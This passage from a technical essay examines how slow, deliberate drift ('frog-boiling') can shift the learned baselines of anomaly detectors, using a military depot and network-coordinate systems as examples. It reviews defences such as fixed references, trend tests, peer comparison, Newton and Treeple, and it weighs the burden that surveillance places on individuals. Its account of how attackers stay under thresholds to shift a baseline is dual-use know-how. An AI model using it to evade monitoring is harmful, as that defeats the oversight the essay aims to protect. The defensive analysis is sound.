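| Time between the two blocks | Difference in average (standard deviations) | Difference in standard errors |
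|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 0.26 | 0.7 |
| 26 weeks | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| 52 weeks | 1.04 | 2.7 |
| 104 weeks | 2.08 | 5.3 |

Comparing current behaviour with data from two years earlier can clearly show a slow shift that is not visible between neighbouring quarters. Comparing across whole years also removes most seasonal variation, which a single fixed average can't do. Each extra comparison adds false alarms, and four tests with a 1% false-alarm rate each can have a combined rate of up to 4%. The method also requires keeping the old data.

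Some software for data streams already compares windows. One example in the survey by Korycki and Krawczyk is ADWIN, which splits an adjustable window into an older and a newer part and signals drift when their averages differ by more than a threshold. Designers usually connect this signal to retraining, which replaces the old model with one built from recent data. This suits a recommendation system whose users' tastes change. In a pattern-of-life system, it would make the shifted behavior the new baseline, so a person should review the signal before it triggers any retraining.

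A trend test doesn't need a reference level. The operator fits a straight line to n weekly counts and divides its slope by the slope's standard error, which is about √(12/n³) standard deviations a week. For a drift of 0.02 standard deviations a week, the expected ratio is only 0.8 after 26 weeks, but 2.2 after a year and 6.1 after two years. Growth that comes in a few jumps, as it did around Taiwan, fits a straight line less well.

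Fitting the trend line to the weekly counts is safer than fitting it to successive baselines. Two 26-week baselines calculated a week apart share 25 of their 26 observations, so they will be close together whether or not there is a trend. The usual formula assumes independent values, so applying it to the baselines would often indicate a trend where there is only random wandering.

### Comparison with similar entities

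Peer comparison removes changes that all the depots share. Each week, the operator subtracts the average count of nine similar depots from the watched depot's count and applies the cumulative-sum test to the difference. If demand rises across the region, all ten counts rise and the difference stays about the same. If the depots otherwise vary independently, the standard deviation of the difference is only about 5% larger than that of the depot's own count, so the test loses little sensitivity.

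One command could order all ten depots to increase their activity, so the operator also needs to test the depot's own count. Alarms on both tests suggest a cause particular to that depot, while an alarm only on the depot's own count suggests a shared cause, such as an economic boom or a mobilisation.

Finding suitable peers is harder than calculating the comparison, because a national headquarters or a major port may have no equivalent. A baseline drawn from a large population avoids the need to choose peers, but its radius is much wider. Comparing individuals with their neighbours can also be unfair, because it puts more suspicion on anyone whose work, health or religion gives them a different routine.

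### Controlling what the baseline learns

The other approach is to limit what gets into the working baseline. In the model that Kloft and Laskov analyse, the system reloads a safe earlier state and temporarily stops updating if false alarms exceed a cap.

Stopping baseline updates when the alarm rate exceeds a cap requires a large population. With 10,000 entities and an expected false-alarm rate of 1%, an ordinary week has about 100 false alarms, with a standard deviation of 10, so a cap of 2% will almost never stop the updates by chance. With ten depots, a single false alarm is 10% of the week's observations, and about one week in ten will have at least one. The operator would have to count alarms over a year or more to learn anything from the alarm rate.

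The rule also works badly when a change affects everybody. A fuel shortage or a pandemic would raise the false-alarm rate across the whole population and stop the updates when the baselines most need updating.

Human review before retraining also works for an entity baseline, which the cap can't protect, but it is slow. *Learn to Adapt* (Kuppa and Le-Khac, 2022) estimates that labelling 0.01% of a million web records would take analysts eight hours, or about five minutes per record. At that speed, reviewing 10,000 entities every week would take 800 hours, or 20 full-time analysts. Reviewing only the 21 or so that trigger a two-sided cumulative-sum test would be much more practical, because two analysts could get through most of them even at half a day per entity.

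A reviewer who sees only the latest change will probably approve it, much as Veracity's witnesses approved each small false claim. Reviewers need to see the original baseline beside the proposed one.

Analysts can also test the proposed baseline on activities they would want to catch. Suppose the depot's new range is 34 to 60 lorries, and the test list includes a week of 60. The old baseline flags that week and the new one accepts it, so the update waits until someone decides whether to approve it. This test measures the loss of warning directly, whatever the speed or cause of the change, and takes almost no computing time. But it only covers activities that someone thought to list, and a very long list would block most updates.

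Recent methods for updating security models, including those in *METANOIA* and *Trident*, still depend on a person or system to judge the new data. An operator could also run a second model with a different task. In the malware experiment by Yang and colleagues, this sometimes caused additional poisoned data to work against the attacker.

Analysts can also set some indicators by hand and exclude them from retraining. They might flag every week with more than 55 departures, or every delivery of blood to a forward base, regardless of the baseline. Such indicators depend on what an operation requires, so repetition can't make the software treat the activity as normal. But repetition can still lead the people who read the alerts to dismiss them, as happened before the invasion of Czechoslovakia. If the depot's average rises to 47, the limit of 55 will produce an alert in about one week in 18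 even when nothing unusual is happening, and someone will want to raise the limit.

Indicators also depend on what analysts think is possible. Israeli officers who doubted that Hamas could carry out its attack plan had little reason to build a list of indicators from it.

### Defences built against frog-boiling

Researchers have built defences specifically against the frog-boiling attack on the network map described earlier. Many such maps use a method called Vivaldi, which treats every pair of computers as if a spring joined them, with a natural length equal to the measured delay between them. A stretched spring pulls the two computers together on the map, and a compressed one pushes them apart.

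Computers joined by springs should obey the laws of motion, as Seibert, Becker and colleagues, in *Securing Virtual Coordinates by Enforcing Physical Laws*, point out. In their system, Newton, each computer discards updates that break any of three rules:

- The forces balance, so the centre of the map should stay at its starting point. If the centre of a computer's randomly chosen contacts is more than 20 milliseconds away, the computer ignores the contact that has pushed hardest in that direction.
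- Computers that are close together should respond to the same forces in similar ways. If a neighbour's reported position is more than 35 milliseconds from the predicted one, the computer rejects it.
- The springs settle over time, so the forces should shrink. Real delays change with internet routes, so Newton applies this rule loosely and ignores only forces far above the median.

Seibert and colleagues simulated 1,740 computers and made 10% of them malicious. A slow attack moved the centre of a map protected by a learned outlier filter to about 140 milliseconds from its starting point. The centre of Newton's map moved about 20 milliseconds before honest computers identified the attackers and ignored them. Newton kept most of its accuracy with half of the computers malicious, but started to lose it at 60%.

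The rules can detect attacks that the others miss. When groups of attackers moved in opposite directions, the centre did not move, so only the other two rules could detect them. Seibert and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the thresholds and stayed just below them. Even with 30% of computers malicious, the error did not increase significantly. Attackers can drift only as far as the tolerance allows from a fixed reference point, but a moving one lets them drift that far again after every update.

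Newton still relies partly on comparison with recent behaviour. Its rule about shrinking forces uses the median of current forces, which malicious computers can control when they make up 70% of the total, because they are then about 54% of a typical computer's contacts. At 35 milliseconds, the neighbour rule caught 84% of malicious updates but also rejected 11% of honest ones. At 10 milliseconds, it caught 98% but rejected 57%. Losing an honest update does little harm when each computer contacts another every second, but an operator couldn't treat 11% of innocent people as suspects.

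No physical law determines how many lorries a depot should send out, and a real increase in traffic would pass any check for physical consistency. The parts of Newton that are useful for pattern-of-life analysis are therefore the fixed point of comparison and the check against neighbours.

A different defence starts from a formal security goal. In *Accurate and Provably Secure Latency Estimation with Treeple*, Chan-Tin and Hopper argue that a map of network delays that has to accept changes can't tell small, consistent lies from ordinary fluctuation. They call a scheme secure if malicious computers can't influence the estimated delay between two honest ones and can only make themselves look further away.

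Their scheme, Treeple, uses routes instead of a map. A small set of trusted computers traces the path to every other computer and signs a record of the path and its delays. To estimate the delay between two computers, Treeple finds the last router their paths have in common and adds the delays from that router to each of them. It repeats this for every trusted computer and uses the lowest total. An honest computer's position doesn't depend on data from other users, so an attacker would have to forge a signature to change it. The proof holds for any number of malicious computers, but it assumes that the trusted ones are honest and that attackers control no routers.

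With 20 trusted computers, Treeple's median error was 26%, compared with 25% for unprotected Vivaldi on the same data set. Its positions were nearly as accurate three weeks later, so it didn't need frequent updates. Chan-Tin and Hopper also point out that security alone is easy, because a scheme that always returned "100 milliseconds" would be perfectly secure but useless. A baseline that never updates has a milder form of this problem, since nobody can shift it but it becomes less accurate over time.

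Applied to the depot, the second part of their goal would mean that nothing the depot does can make its later activity look more normal. A fixed reference meets that condition, but a moving entity baseline can't, however well the operator protects the data, because it relearns from data the depot itself generates.

In *Securing Application‐Level Topology Estimation Networks*, Seibert, Nita-Rotaru and colleagues (2012) trained three standard classifiers to recognise the attack itself, using examples of normal and malicious behaviour. The best one caught 97% of frog-boiling cases with a false-alarm rate of 4%, while the worst caught 80% with a rate of 21%. Raw measurements didn't work as inputs, so the classifiers needed data on how the error had changed over the previous four time steps and whether that change was speeding up or slowing down.

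Such a classifier would be difficult to use on human routine because there are no confirmed examples of gradual baseline shifting to train it on, and four weeks of the depot's drift add up to only 0.08 standard deviations. If ten of 10,000 entities were shifting their baselines, even a detector that matched the best result's rates would flag about 409 entities for analysts to review, of which about ten would be correct.

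### Detectors designed for hostile drift

Korycki and Krawczyk built a drift detector meant to follow real changes while resisting false ones. It uses a small neural network that stores a compressed description of recent data. The detector measures how badly the network reconstructs each new batch and fits a trend line to the errors. Its learning method limits the influence of corrupted records. They report that it was robust on streams with complete labels and on streams with few labels.

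Testing the error for a trend may not reveal a slow shift. If the depot's activity drifts by a steady 0.02 standard deviations a week, its 26-week average always trails by 0.27 standard deviations, so the error stays constant while the baseline keeps moving. A neural network that continually relearns could behave the same way, which is a good reason to test the baseline for a trend as well.

Kuppa and Le-Khac designed a detector that groups similar records and separates different classes. It compares each new record with individual examples and with whole groups, and creates a new class when enough unfamiliar records accumulate. They describe it as accurate and robust to hostile drift on two computer-security datasets. The attacker they assume knows the distribution of the training data but not the retraining schedule, which is more realistic than the complete knowledge assumed in many earlier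 tests.

Both designs look for a feature that distinguishes hostile records from innocent ones. Malicious network traffic may have such a feature, but records of the depot's real lorries may not, in which case a better model would not help.

### What to do with an unexplained change

A drift test can show that behaviour has changed, but not why. Running the two-sided cumulative-sum test on 10,000 entities for a year will produce about 1,100 alarms by chance. If another 1,000 entities change for innocent reasons and one is deliberately shifting its baseline, only one alarm in about 2,100 will come from the deliberate shift.

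Analysts can narrow down the alarms without knowing anyone's motives. Further weeks of data will clear most of the chance alarms, leaving odds of about 1 to 1,000 that a remaining change is deliberate. If analysts can find an ordinary explanation for nine out of ten innocent changes, and the deliberate one has none, the odds among unexplained changes rise to 1 to 100. Evidence that is 50 times as likely in a deliberate case as in an innocent one would then bring the odds to 1 to 2, or a probability of one in three. These inputs are all assumptions, but they illustrate how an innocent explanation can remain more likely even after a long process of elimination.

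The last piece of evidence has to come from a source that reveals something about purpose, such as a written order. Satellite images, fuel receipts and road cameras can all confirm that the depot is busier, but they record the same lorries, so they aren't separate reasons for suspicion. Similarly, two reports from one informant should count once.

Finding an explanation doesn't settle the question either, since a genuine contract or exercise can still provide cover. But an analyst can respond to the loss of warning without deciding whether the shift was innocent. Once the depot's baseline has moved to 47, weekly counts from 54 to 60 no longer raise an alert. The analyst can use the new baseline for everyday alerts and keep a separate flag for weeks in that range. At an average of 47, innocent variation will trigger the flag in about one week in nine. Flags on twenty depots would produce about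 two extra alerts a week, which is manageable. Flags on a thousand would produce more than 100, so the analyst has to reserve them for entities that could do serious harm.

The analyst can also look more closely at features that ordinary growth wouldn't change. For the depot, these might include medical deliveries, cancelled leave or lorries that don't return. If they stay normal, the analyst has some reassurance, though not about preparations that can wait until the last day.

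### The burden on people whose lives change

These safeguards are easier to justify for a military depot than for a person. People change their routines gradually when they become ill, care for a parent, lose work, have a child or become more religious. A detector with a short window adapts to such changes and does not flag those people, whereas a long-term drift test is designed to detect the changes.

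The system will also flag people whose routines haven't changed. With a false alarm every 465 weeks on average, such a person has about a 43% chance of at least one in five years. If the system tests ten independent features of their routine, at least one false alarm in that time is almost certain.

An alarm may do little harm, but the search for an explanation can. Independent evidence of a person's motives can come from their messages, finances and acquaintances. People whose reasons leave no record, such as someone who visits a sick friend every evening, are the most likely to remain under suspicion. They usually can't explain themselves because they don't know that anyone is asking.

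An operator can reduce the harm to the people being monitored by checking public events, peer groups and existing records before collecting anything new. The fixed reference can often be a few averages and standard deviations instead of years of detailed movements, although analysts could not then re-examine an old week when a new question arose. An expiry date on unexplained flags would keep a harmless change from staying on someone's record for years. It would also delete some useful warnings, and nobody can calculate how many without knowing how often slow changes precede an attack.
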